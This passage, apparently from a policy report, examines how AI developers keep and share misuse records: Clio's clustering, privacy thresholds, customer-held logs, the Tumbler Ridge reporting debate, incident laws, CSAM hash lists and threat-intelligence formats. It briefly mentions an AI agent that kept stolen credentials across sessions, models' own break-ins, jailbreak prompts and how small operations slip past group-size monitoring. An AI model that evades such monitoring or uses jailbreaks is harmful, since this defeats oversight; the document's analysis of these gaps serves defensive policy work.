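In Clio, a model instructed to leave out names and other identifying details writes a short summary of each conversation. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses them to group the summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group, such as "help with job applications". Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a further automated check removes descriptions that still seem to identify someone. Staff see the remaining groups, arranged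 from broad topics to narrow ones.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse, and found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, so Clio grouped them together. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Developers can use such results to keep innocent people out of the misuse log.

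The spam network was easy to spot because it was large and repetitive, but the one-man fake-news operation in Bangladesh used just 29 accounts. If a system showed only groups with at least 100 accounts (a hypothetical threshold), it could never show the operation as a group of its own, even if it analysed every conversation on the service. Clio's sorting method places every conversation in some group, so the operation's conversations would probably end up among thousands of honest requests for help with news articles. The model that describes the group would receive mostly honest requests.

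The Yemeni rocket group's conversations would probably be hidden the same way, grouped with others about control software. Lowering the size threshold would reveal smaller operations, but also smaller groups of innocent people. For example, a group of six conversations about payroll at one hospital might identify everyone who took part in them.

Later work has made this trade-off more exact. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, which produces similar summaries with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record can affect a result. In the guarantee's simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where the designer chooses ε. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose a summary would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning missile guidance without a certain conversation. Including that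 conversation can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

The formula also applies to conversations that deserve attention. A system that reliably reported a lone attacker's single conversation would break the guarantee, because its output would depend heavily on one record. An attacker with dozens of conversations has less mathematical protection, since the factor multiplies with each one, but a system that reports only large groups is still likely to miss him.

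Developers can avoid this by grouping summaries by account instead of by topic, as Anthropic does when it looks for suspicious accounts, but the method then no longer hides individuals from the staff who use it. It lets investigators read less about a suspect, but they still need the original text to check whether the summary was fair.

Neither kind of summary requires the developer to give up the conversations. Clio started from text that Anthropic already stored, and it excluded businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). A developer could in principle summarise each conversation immediately and delete the original. It could then count topics for years, but it could not search the originals to answer a new question, as Anthropic did with its old test runs.

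### What is left for threat research

Private Safety Processing and EFS may detect attacks about as well as the June rule did, at least inside a single customer's account, because monitoring depends on access to the text, not on who pays to store it. Neither company has published detection rates that would settle this. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor could find that sort of pattern by reading sessions together.

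But an alert that gives only a category and a severity is a poor source for research. It would not have revealed the Yemeni group's failed rocket test or the purpose of the Russian operators' think tank, and Anthropic could not have used it to correct its account of its own models' break-ins.

Alerts could also help measure how common misuse is, since a developer could publish the number of alerts per million requests. But the developer would need to correct that number for false alarms, which can far outnumber real cases. Without the text of the conversations, it has to rely on customers to report which alerts were real, and a customer who is misusing the model will say the alert was false.

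OpenAI lets customers share text to appeal, explain legitimate activity or help investigate confirmed abuse. A firm whose access keys were stolen has good reason to share, as does a security trainer who wants his account back, but the thief has none. A bank may want to help but be forbidden to because the text contains information about its clients. A research collection built on consent would therefore include many victims and false alarms, but few of the people threat researchers most want to understand.

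Connecting victims to one another would also be harder. When affiliates of ShinyHunters stole AI keys from several organisations, EFS could have warned each of them, which is an advantage over a system that alerts only the developer. But each victim would have received a separate case about its own account, and two alerts marked "stolen credentials" on the same afternoon are weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

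The hardest case is when the customer is the misuser. If the marketing firm's owner is running the payroll fraud, the alert goes to him, so he learns that the activity was flagged. He also controls the storage, and his own staff decide how to respond. OpenAI can close his account based on its limited signal, but it doesn't have the false login address and can't send it to the hospital. Safety Retention would let OpenAI read his later flagged conversations, but only after a written warning, which would lead a careful fraudster to stop using the account. It also can't recover text that OpenAI never stored.

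Customers that store their own conversations should rarely be the ones misusing the model, because they have to qualify for these arrangements, and those that do, such as large banks, are unlikely to run phishing schemes. But a fake company can look respectable, and a government agency can be a real customer with a harmful project, like the intelligence service in Mali that commissioned a surveillance system. A developer could reduce the risk by reserving customer storage for organisations whose identity and business it has checked, and by requiring them to keep the text behind a serious alert for a fixed time so that an outside investigator or a court could still obtain it. A dishonest customer might delete the text anyway, but that would break its contract and perhaps the law.

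Even an honest customer may have no one to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to handle the alerts itself. A large bank already employs people for this, but a clinic with ten staff may leave its Safety Cases unopened for months.

Both systems are for businesses, so for now threat research loses less than these examples might suggest. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts on ChatGPT. The June rule did not affect Anthropic's consumer plans because the company already stored those chats, and it still stores them for the standard periods. The operators who used ordinary ChatGPT accounts to write reports for their superior would leave the same evidence today.

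Business customers can therefore get more privacy than individual users. A bank can keep its conversations encrypted under its own keys and have its own staff review the alerts, while Anthropic may keep a nurse's flagged question about overdoses for two years. Part of the difference reflects bargaining power, since banks could threaten to take their business elsewhere. Another part is harder to remove, because a bank has a security department that can investigate an employee. A person using a chatbot at home has no such department, and an alert sent to the customer would go straight to the suspect.

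## Does holding a record create a duty to report it?

When someone at home describes violence to a chatbot, the developer may be the only outsider who knows. Privacy laws generally let the developer warn the police in an emergency (the US Stored Communications Act has an exception for this), but few laws require it to. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 made that gap a political issue.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

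In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her to the police, O'Leary wrote, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

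Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the authorities. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to do so. Fortune's summary (2026) attributes the decision to those employees, while The Decoder attributes it to management. The province of British Columbia has since alleged that safety staff recommended a report and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them.

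On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where she killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. When her name became public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

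Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June account. Global News asked when the changes had taken effect and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to the flags it already held and might have found the June account in time.

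Solomon asked for a search of this kind in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). He later said that OpenAI would review its old cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, a Canadian technology site (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

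### What a report could have changed

Longer retention would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI had the conversations and its staff had discussed them. The record became useful later, when the company reconsidered its decision. A developer that deleted flagged chats after 30 days could do only about a twelfth of the search Solomon requested. However, the case is weak evidence about OpenAI's normal retention rules, because the court order in the New York Times lawsuit already required it to preserve chats in June 2025.

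Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to take it seriously, find her, and have legal grounds to do something that still made a difference eight months later. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance the police would have visited her, a 20% chance that a visit would have led to treatment or the removal of weapons, and a 50% chance that this would have stopped her. The report would then have had a 5% chance of preventing the attack.

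A 5% chance of saving eight lives easily justifies a phone call, but in June OpenAI did not know that this user would become a killer. OpenAI knew her only as one of many users who write about violence, and any rule that required reporting her would have required reporting a lot of them.

### What liability encourages

Courts may decide how much a developer must pay for failing to report. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting have sued OpenAI, and a lawyer expected them to seek US$1 billion, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. In September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits. The provincial premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits because it had left a mediation process, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit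 in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The suit seeks damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

If staying silent about a known threat can cost a developer US$1 billion in a lawsuit, and a report costs it $1,000 in staff time, a developer that considered only money would report anyone with more than a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack. This assumes that it would certainly lose the lawsuit if it stayed silent and an attack followed, and that a report would fully protect it. Such a rule would cover many people who had only written something angry about a weapon. The developer's calculation leaves out the harm to innocent people, such as having armed officers come to their door.

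If liability depends on what the developer knew, the developer can protect itself by knowing less, for example by running fewer classifiers, having fewer people read the results, or deleting flags before anyone reviews them. American internet companies faced a similar choice in the 1990s over defamatory posts. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a publication it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under these rulings, a company was safer if it didn't review what it carried. Congress removed this penalty for moderation in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

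Courts can discourage deliberate ignorance by asking what a company should have known. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while an AI developer's reviewer has only text from a stranger. A "should have known" rule for chatbots would also push developers to monitor all users more closely.

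When customers store the records, it is harder to say what OpenAI knows, because an alert such as "violence, high" doesn't describe a plan that the company could report to the police.

### Where to set the threshold

A narrow legal threshold, such as a credible and imminent danger of death or serious injury, would limit both problems. Developers would know when they had to act, and novelists and people venting their anger would mostly stay out of police files. This rule would not require developers to report the payroll thief, since he threatens nobody's life.

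Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a serious attack. Under the strict test, the developer reports 200 people, including four of the ten. If it drops the requirement that the danger be imminent, it reports 5,000, including eight. The looser rule finds four more attackers but also reports 4,796 more innocent people to the police. If each report of a real attacker has a 5% chance of preventing the attack, the developer has to make about 24,000 extra reports, on average, to prevent one attack. People who agree on all of these invented numbers could still disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

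Tumbler Ridge exposes a serious weakness in the imminence test. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense, even for someone who could have foreseen it. A law that copied OpenAI's old test might not have required a report, depending on the wording. The Standard quotes OpenAI as having looked for a "credible or imminent" plan, while O'Leary wrote "credible and imminent". With "or", the law would require a report of a credible plan even if the attack were months away.

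In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a psychiatrist could disclose an accused man's detailed plan to kidnap and kill women. The man's lawyer had arranged their interview, so legal privilege protected it. The court allowed disclosure when a danger is clear, serious and imminent, but held that a threat could be urgent even if it would be carried out some time in the future. A reporting law could likewise require a specific and believable threat without requiring a date. A developer would still have to judge whether a threat met that standard, without having interviewed the person as the psychiatrist had.

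Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told The Logic that if the government wants a role, it will have to define the threshold "very narrowly". The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the duty to disclose risks was an important question but separate from his findings on OpenAI's training data, and suggested that Parliament might take it up. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada raised a more basic objection, asking how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

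### Canada's proposed rules

The Canadian government has so far avoided answering this question. Its Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, would regulate both chatbots and social media but would not require anyone to report a user to the police. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The operator would also have to publish its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications it made. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to be transparent rather than a duty to act.

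Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal campaign group, expects the bill to increase reporting anyway. In an opinion article for the Epoch Times, he argues that vague duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will lead companies to keep more records, monitor users more and pass false positives to the police. The police could then read conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. He overstates one point, since the bill would require chatbots to direct the user to a crisis service, not to send the conversation there. But his argument about incentives is sound, because a company that has published a figure of zero for police notifications will face criticism after the next shooting.

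The bill's new regulator could reduce the vagueness. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out that the regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Parliament may also change the bill, which was before a House of Commons committee in early December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected amendments.

The bill would require a social media company that removes content inciting violence to preserve it for a year and then destroy it, unless a court order or a police demand required otherwise. The part on chatbots contains no such rule, so an operator could delete a conversation like the one from June 2025 as soon as it had banned the account.

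### What incident-reporting laws cover

Several places already require AI developers to report incidents, but most of these laws focus on dangerous models rather than on people who misuse them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include certain thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), some losses of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as help with a biological weapon.

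A user who built such a weapon with a model's help could therefore trigger a report, but only after the harm had occurred. Conversations about a school shooting would not trigger one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

The EU's AI Act is broader, though its duty also begins only after harm has occurred. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must track, document and report serious incidents. These include any incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, so a killing planned with a chatbot's help might count.

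Article 18 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to creating a duty to report a dangerous user. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely. Hosting services store information at their users' request, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one.

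| Law | Does it cover misuse by a user? | Must the developer keep the conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if catastrophic harm results | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No |
| EU, AI Act | Arguably, after a death or other serious harm | Must document incidents; no general duty to keep logs |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | No |
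| Canada, Bill C-34 (proposed) | No duty to report; criteria and counts published | No, for chatbots |

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. That could include the conversations behind the incident, but only if they still exist when the company learns of it. A duty that begins only when a developer discovers an incident also gives the developer a reason not to look. The Digital Services Act reduces that incentive because, under it, a service doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates voluntarily in good faith.

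### Why police reports and research need separate channels

To act on a report about one person, police need her name, location and exact words, perhaps within the hour, and someone first has to read the rest of the account to check that she isn't writing fiction. A researcher studying how people discuss violence with chatbots needs thousands of conversations, usually without names, and can wait months for them.

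If the police could search the research collection for suspects, people with violent thoughts would have good reason to hide them from a chatbot. Researchers would lose the conversations they most need to understand, and the chatbot couldn't refer those people to sources of help. The developer would also have a weaker legal case in the EU for keeping the collection, and in the US a search done for the police may need a warrant.

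Research data would serve the police badly. A researcher who found a threat in a pseudonymised sample from last spring would have to ask the developer to identify the writer, and the answer might come too late. Data from police referrals has a different flaw. It records whom reviewers suspected, so a classifier trained on it to detect dangerous people would learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

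Bill C-34 largely separates researchers' access to records from reports to the police. Accredited researchers could obtain only data listed in an operator's inventory, which need not include users' conversations with the chatbot. The operator also could not tell them the circumstances in which it had notified the police. This protects investigations and users, but it would also prevent researchers from checking whether the referrals were justified. Researchers could learn much of this from counts of how many reports led to a seized weapon, a hospital admission or nothing. The police have those figures, but the bill's transparency rules for chatbots apply only to operators.

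## What does the sharing of child-abuse image hashes show?

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even when nobody's life is in immediate danger. Many companies also use shared lists of hashes to recognise known images. If AI developers could share misuse records in the same way, they could help one another while exposing very few bystanders. That depends on how similar suspicious conversations are to illegal photographs.

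### How a computer recognises a known picture

With an ordinary hash, changing one dot of a picture produces a completely different code, so an offender could avoid a match by saving the file in another format. Software computes a perceptual hash from what the picture looks like, and similar pictures get similar codes. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the free release of one such method, PDQ, which works roughly as follows:

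1. The software averages small areas of the picture to get a coarse version of it.
2. It breaks the coarse version down into 256 patterns of light and dark, some broad and some fine, and measures how much of each the picture contains.
3. It writes a 1 for every measurement above the median and a 0 for every other.

To compare two pictures, the software counts how many of the 256 bits in their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. PDQ's specification, quoted on the software site pkg.go.dev, recommends treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. If someone uploads a smaller copy of an abuse image whose hash is on a list, and the two hashes differ in 12 bits, the copy matches.

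If the bits in a hash were independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 10^37 comparisons. False matches happen more often than that because real pictures often resemble each other (many show a head and shoulders against a plain background). False matches also become more frequent when a company raises the threshold to catch more altered copies.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. PDQ recognised 99.96% of copies saved in another format, but missed just over half of those with a large, solid watermark. Cutting off less than 5% of a picture was enough to prevent a match. To catch cropped copies, a company would need extra hashes for each picture and a matching threshold of nearly 60, which would produce more false matches. Companies often combine several tools instead. The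 Tech Coalition, a child-safety industry group, reports that 37 of its members used Microsoft's PhotoDNA in 2025, 21 used Safer Hash and 13 used PDQ.

### From a checked picture to a police report

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that receives reports of child exploitation and passes them to the police, keeps one of the main hash lists. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 the list contained more than 12.1 million hashes, which NCMEC shared with 78 companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keeps another list in Britain. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, assessors look at every item and grade its severity, and a separate team checks their decisions. The assessors graded 514,831 images and videos in 2025. The work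 is distressing, and doing it without legal permission could be a crime.

Sharing hashes is worth the effort because the same images and videos keep reappearing. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material NCMEC receives. Of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent it in 2025, only 7.3 million were unique. Once analysts have labelled a video, software can recognise the other copies, and far fewer people have to watch them.

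Suppose a user uploads a picture whose hash is on the list to a storage service. The service's software finds the match, and an employee may look at the picture to confirm it. The company then reports the user to NCMEC's CyberTipline, ideally with the file, the account details and an IP address. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and refers the report to the police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads by users outside the US. The other 77 companies that use the list learn nothing about this user, because a hash identifies only the picture.

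However, a hash can still reveal something of the picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that an attacker can approximate the original from the hash alone, for PDQ and several other hashing methods. This is a particular worry for NCMEC's Take It Down service, which shares hashes that people submit of explicit pictures of themselves as minors. Some of these pictures may never have circulated.

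### When companies must report, and when they may look

US companies must report the CSAM they find but, as the *Rosenow* ruling noted, do not have to search for it. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, which people often commit through messages. The Act also requires companies to preserve what they report for one year instead of 90 days, which was often too short for the police. A developer that normally deletes conversations after 30 days must therefore keep a reported one about twelve times as long.

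OpenAI also cited the reporting duty in August, when it announced Private Safety Processing, as its reason for keeping suspected CSAM images even under zero data retention (ZDR). The duty only partly explains this, since OpenAI chose to scan the images in the first place. But once it scans, it needs to keep a suspicious image long enough for someone to check and report it. The exception is narrow, because it applies to flagged images and doesn't give OpenAI general permission to keep the customer's text.

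In the EU, the dispute is about whether companies may scan at all. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exemption lets messaging services scan for CSAM voluntarily. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 and that the EU has since restored it until 3 April 2028. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that it therefore doesn't apply to WhatsApp or Signal.

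The renewal narrowly survived a vote in the European Parliament, whose *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records 314 votes for rejecting the governments' text and 276 against. Rejection failed because it needed an absolute majority of 360, according to the Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

The exemption is for services that carry messages between people. A chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, so a developer that scans uploads in Europe probably has to justify the scanning under the GDPR instead.

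### What 21 million reports achieve

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day. Over the year it escalated more than 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. The share of all reports that the police could act on can't be calculated from NCMEC's figures. It counts 18.8 million "referrals", which contain enough information for the police, and 4.5 million "informational" reports, which lack it or concern pictures already reported many times, but these add up to two million more than the total it received.

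Over 10% of companies' reports did not contain enough information to work out where the offence happened. At twelve companies, including Amazon's AI division, Character.AI's parent company and xAI, more than half the reports had this problem. NCMEC says Amazon's and xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

Amazon's reports had already distorted the statistics. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Amazon made 1.1 million of them. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, explains that Amazon had compared its AI training data with hashes of known abuse images, using a deliberately loose threshold that its spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives". CSAM is probably rare in such data, so false matches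 could easily outnumber real ones, just as innocent users outnumber misusers in an unreviewed misuse log.

NCMEC could do nothing with these reports because they contained almost no information about where the pictures came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not even include the file or its hash (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the data came from third parties and would not support useful reports (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The warning was honest, but it doesn't explain why a company that gathers pictures on this scale couldn't record the source of each one.

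The public also misunderstood the numbers for about six months. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for several reasons. When NCMEC disclosed 485,000 such reports for the first half of 2025, The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which says none of them concerned AI-generated material.

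Companies also failed to mark many AI-generated images and videos. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in the reports, while the companies had marked just over 11,000. NCMEC could correct the companies' labels because it had the files.

Even a detailed report can be wrong. The New York Times described such a case in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them. Google closed the account, which held years of his emails and photographs, and reported him. The police obtained his data with a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

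This mistake came from a classifier that Google uses to detect abuse images nobody has catalogued yet. A hash list would not have flagged the photographs, because they were new. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone that a nurse had asked for them. Developers' classifiers for fraud and weapons are also applied to new material, so their mistakes are likely to resemble this one more than a false hash match.

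### Sharing accounts as well as pictures

Because a hash doesn't identify the uploader, an offender banned by one service can move to another. In 2023 the Tech Coalition launched a programme called Lantern to deal with this. A member that finds child exploitation on its service can share a "signal" with the others, such as a web address, a hash or an account name. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 member companies, including three financial institutions.

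In one case, Meta was investigating a man who shared new abuse material and appeared to arrange payments related to it. The payments company Block used Meta's signals to find a network of 18 accounts suspected of buying or selling CSAM. Without those signals, Block would have struggled to recognise what the payments were for. The police later made several arrests.

Two of the offences that Lantern tracks, grooming and sextortion, happen largely in conversation. In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual pictures. Companies share quite different information about these offences than they do in Lantern as a whole.

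| Signals shared in 2025 | All of Lantern | Grooming | Sextortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 36 | 33 |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 20 | 9 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 36 | 0 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 2,283 | 1,173 |
| Total | 983,602 | 2,375 | 1,215 |

Account information makes up less than 1% of all signals, but about 96% of signals about grooming and 97% of signals about sextortion. In these cases there is seldom a known file to hash, so companies mostly share details of the suspect. AI developers would probably also have to share suspects' details for much of the misuse they find.

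This puts innocent people at greater risk. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, notes that signals can include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact details. A mistaken signal could cause trouble for someone on several social networks and with a payment service. To prevent this, a company must review a case manually before sharing it, and the others must investigate it themselves and find a breach of their own rules before they act. Lantern does not support automatic bans. It also has a retention schedule and stricter rules for suspects who are minors, and members removed 44,210 signals in 2025.

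Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts that year, in addition to what the company that shared the signal had already done. The real number may be higher, since reporting results is voluntary. The Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many signals were wrong, so outsiders can't judge how well the reviews protect people.

Lantern has only begun to deal with AI. Signals about AI-related abuse rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all of them came from social media companies, and most were links to apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI services in 2026. Some members already share prompts, which are parts of a full record, but Lantern counts them together with keywords, so the number of prompts shared is unclear.

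### A terrorism list that outsiders can't check

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar hash list for terrorist and violent extremist material. At the end of 2025, the list held about 2.4 million hashes and GIFCT had 39 member companies, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined in 2025, and X, a founding member as Twitter, left.

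Deciding what belongs on this list is harder. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes*, which describes another list of this kind, points out that context often determines whether such material breaks the law or a platform's rules. An execution video may be propaganda on a supporter's page and evidence in a human-rights archive, but its hash is the same in both places.

Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022) argues that, because there is no agreed international definition of terrorism, the public has to trust the definition GIFCT and its members use. It adds that companies are rarely open about their mistakes. Publishing the hashes would not solve this, because nobody can tell from a hash what the video contains. Publishing the videos themselves would spread them.

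GIFCT has responded to some of this criticism. GIFCT (2022) reported on its first review of a sample of hashes, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes work with a terrorism research consortium to make the list more accurate and transparent. These reviews should reduce mistakes, but they don't let independent critics choose which entries to examine. Outsiders can't freely inspect NCMEC's pictures either, but that causes less trouble because people disagree much less about what counts as child abuse than about what counts as terrorism.

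### How far a conversation resembles a photograph

GIFCT says its list covered about 280,000 different images, 90,000 videos and only 200 texts in 2022. The payroll email from the hospital example helps to explain why there were so few texts.

An abuse image is illegal for almost anyone to possess, but the email is part of a fraud if the thief sends it and a lawful exercise if the trainer does. The thief can also ask the model for a new version for each hospital, and a hash of the first email would not match the others. A program that compared meanings might find them all, but it would also match the trainer's email, so a reviewer who had confirmed one fraud would still have to investigate the next similar email.

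| Record | Illegal whoever holds it? | Does it recur in copies? | Does one check settle later cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM image uploaded to a model | Almost always | Often | Usually |
| Address of a false login page | No, but few honest uses | Yes, while the site is in use | Usually, for a short time |
| Jailbreak prompt copied from a forum | No | Often | Only partly |
| Payroll email | No | Seldom | No |
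| Conversation about violence | Rarely | Seldom | No |

Uploaded abuse images come closest, and NCMEC's system already handles them. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate CSAM. In more than 145,000 other reports, which included no prompts, users had altered or otherwise used a CSAM file with AI. Only about 3,000 reports concerned other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat. The address of the false login page is also a good candidate, since a developer can share it without naming any of the six employees.

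Jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get past a model's safeguards, are a harder case. People copy them from one another, so the same text can reach several developers. A developer could share a hash of the prompt with little risk to anyone's privacy, but changing one word would prevent an ordinary hash from matching. Sharing the text itself would let other developers test it on their own models and look for variants, but if it leaked, more people could use it. Even an exact match would justify only a closer look at the account, because professional safeguard testers use the same prompts.

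## How do security teams exchange threat information, and do AI developers do the same?

If the developer finds the payroll thief's fake login page in its records, it could warn every hospital in the country, including the one he targeted. Security teams have exchanged warnings like this for more than two decades, using standard formats and rules. AI developers agreed on their own exchange in March 2025. They designed it mainly for dangers specific to advanced models, so an ordinary fraud against a hospital barely fits its scope.

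### From a conversation to a shared warning

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive that encouraged industries to organise against cyberattacks. Industries including banking, healthcare and energy now have their own. A hospital can report an attack to its ISAC in the morning, and the ISAC's analysts can check the report, remove the hospital's name and warn other members by the afternoon.

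Much of the exchange is automated, commonly using a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which breaks a report into linked parts. The false login page would be one part and the thief another, and the link between them could have its own confidence score. A hospital could therefore block the page even if it doubted the claim about who built it. A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), defines how computers exchange these parts. A member's software regularly checks the ISAC's server for new information and can pass new addresses directly to the program that blocks them.

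The sender uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to set how far a warning may spread:

- TLP:RED is only for the people who receive it directly.
- TLP:AMBER lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know. (A stricter version excludes clients.)
- TLP:GREEN lets them tell their wider professional community, but not the public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Nothing technical stops a recipient from ignoring the colour, but a member that leaks a red warning may not get another.

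Suppose the developer wants to warn the health sector's ISAC about the payroll fraud. An analyst would turn the misuse log into an entry like this:

| What the misuse log holds | What goes into the shared entry |
|---|---|
| Address of the false login page | The address, as the indicator |
| Date the thief asked for the page | A start date, and an expiry date two weeks later |
| Prompts and responses | One sentence: the page imitates a hospital's payroll login, and staff receive the link by email |
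| Name of the hospital | "Hospital, United States" |
| Names and email addresses of six employees | Nothing |
| Thief's name, payment details and account history | Nothing |
| Classifier score and reviewer's note | Confidence of 80 out of 100 |
| No equivalent | TLP:GREEN |

The analyst leaves out nearly all the personal data, because a hospital doesn't need it to block a page. Some can remain, since the web address might include the hospital's name or even an employee's. If the analyst added the IP address the thief worked from, it could identify him or point to an innocent person whose computer he had hijacked.

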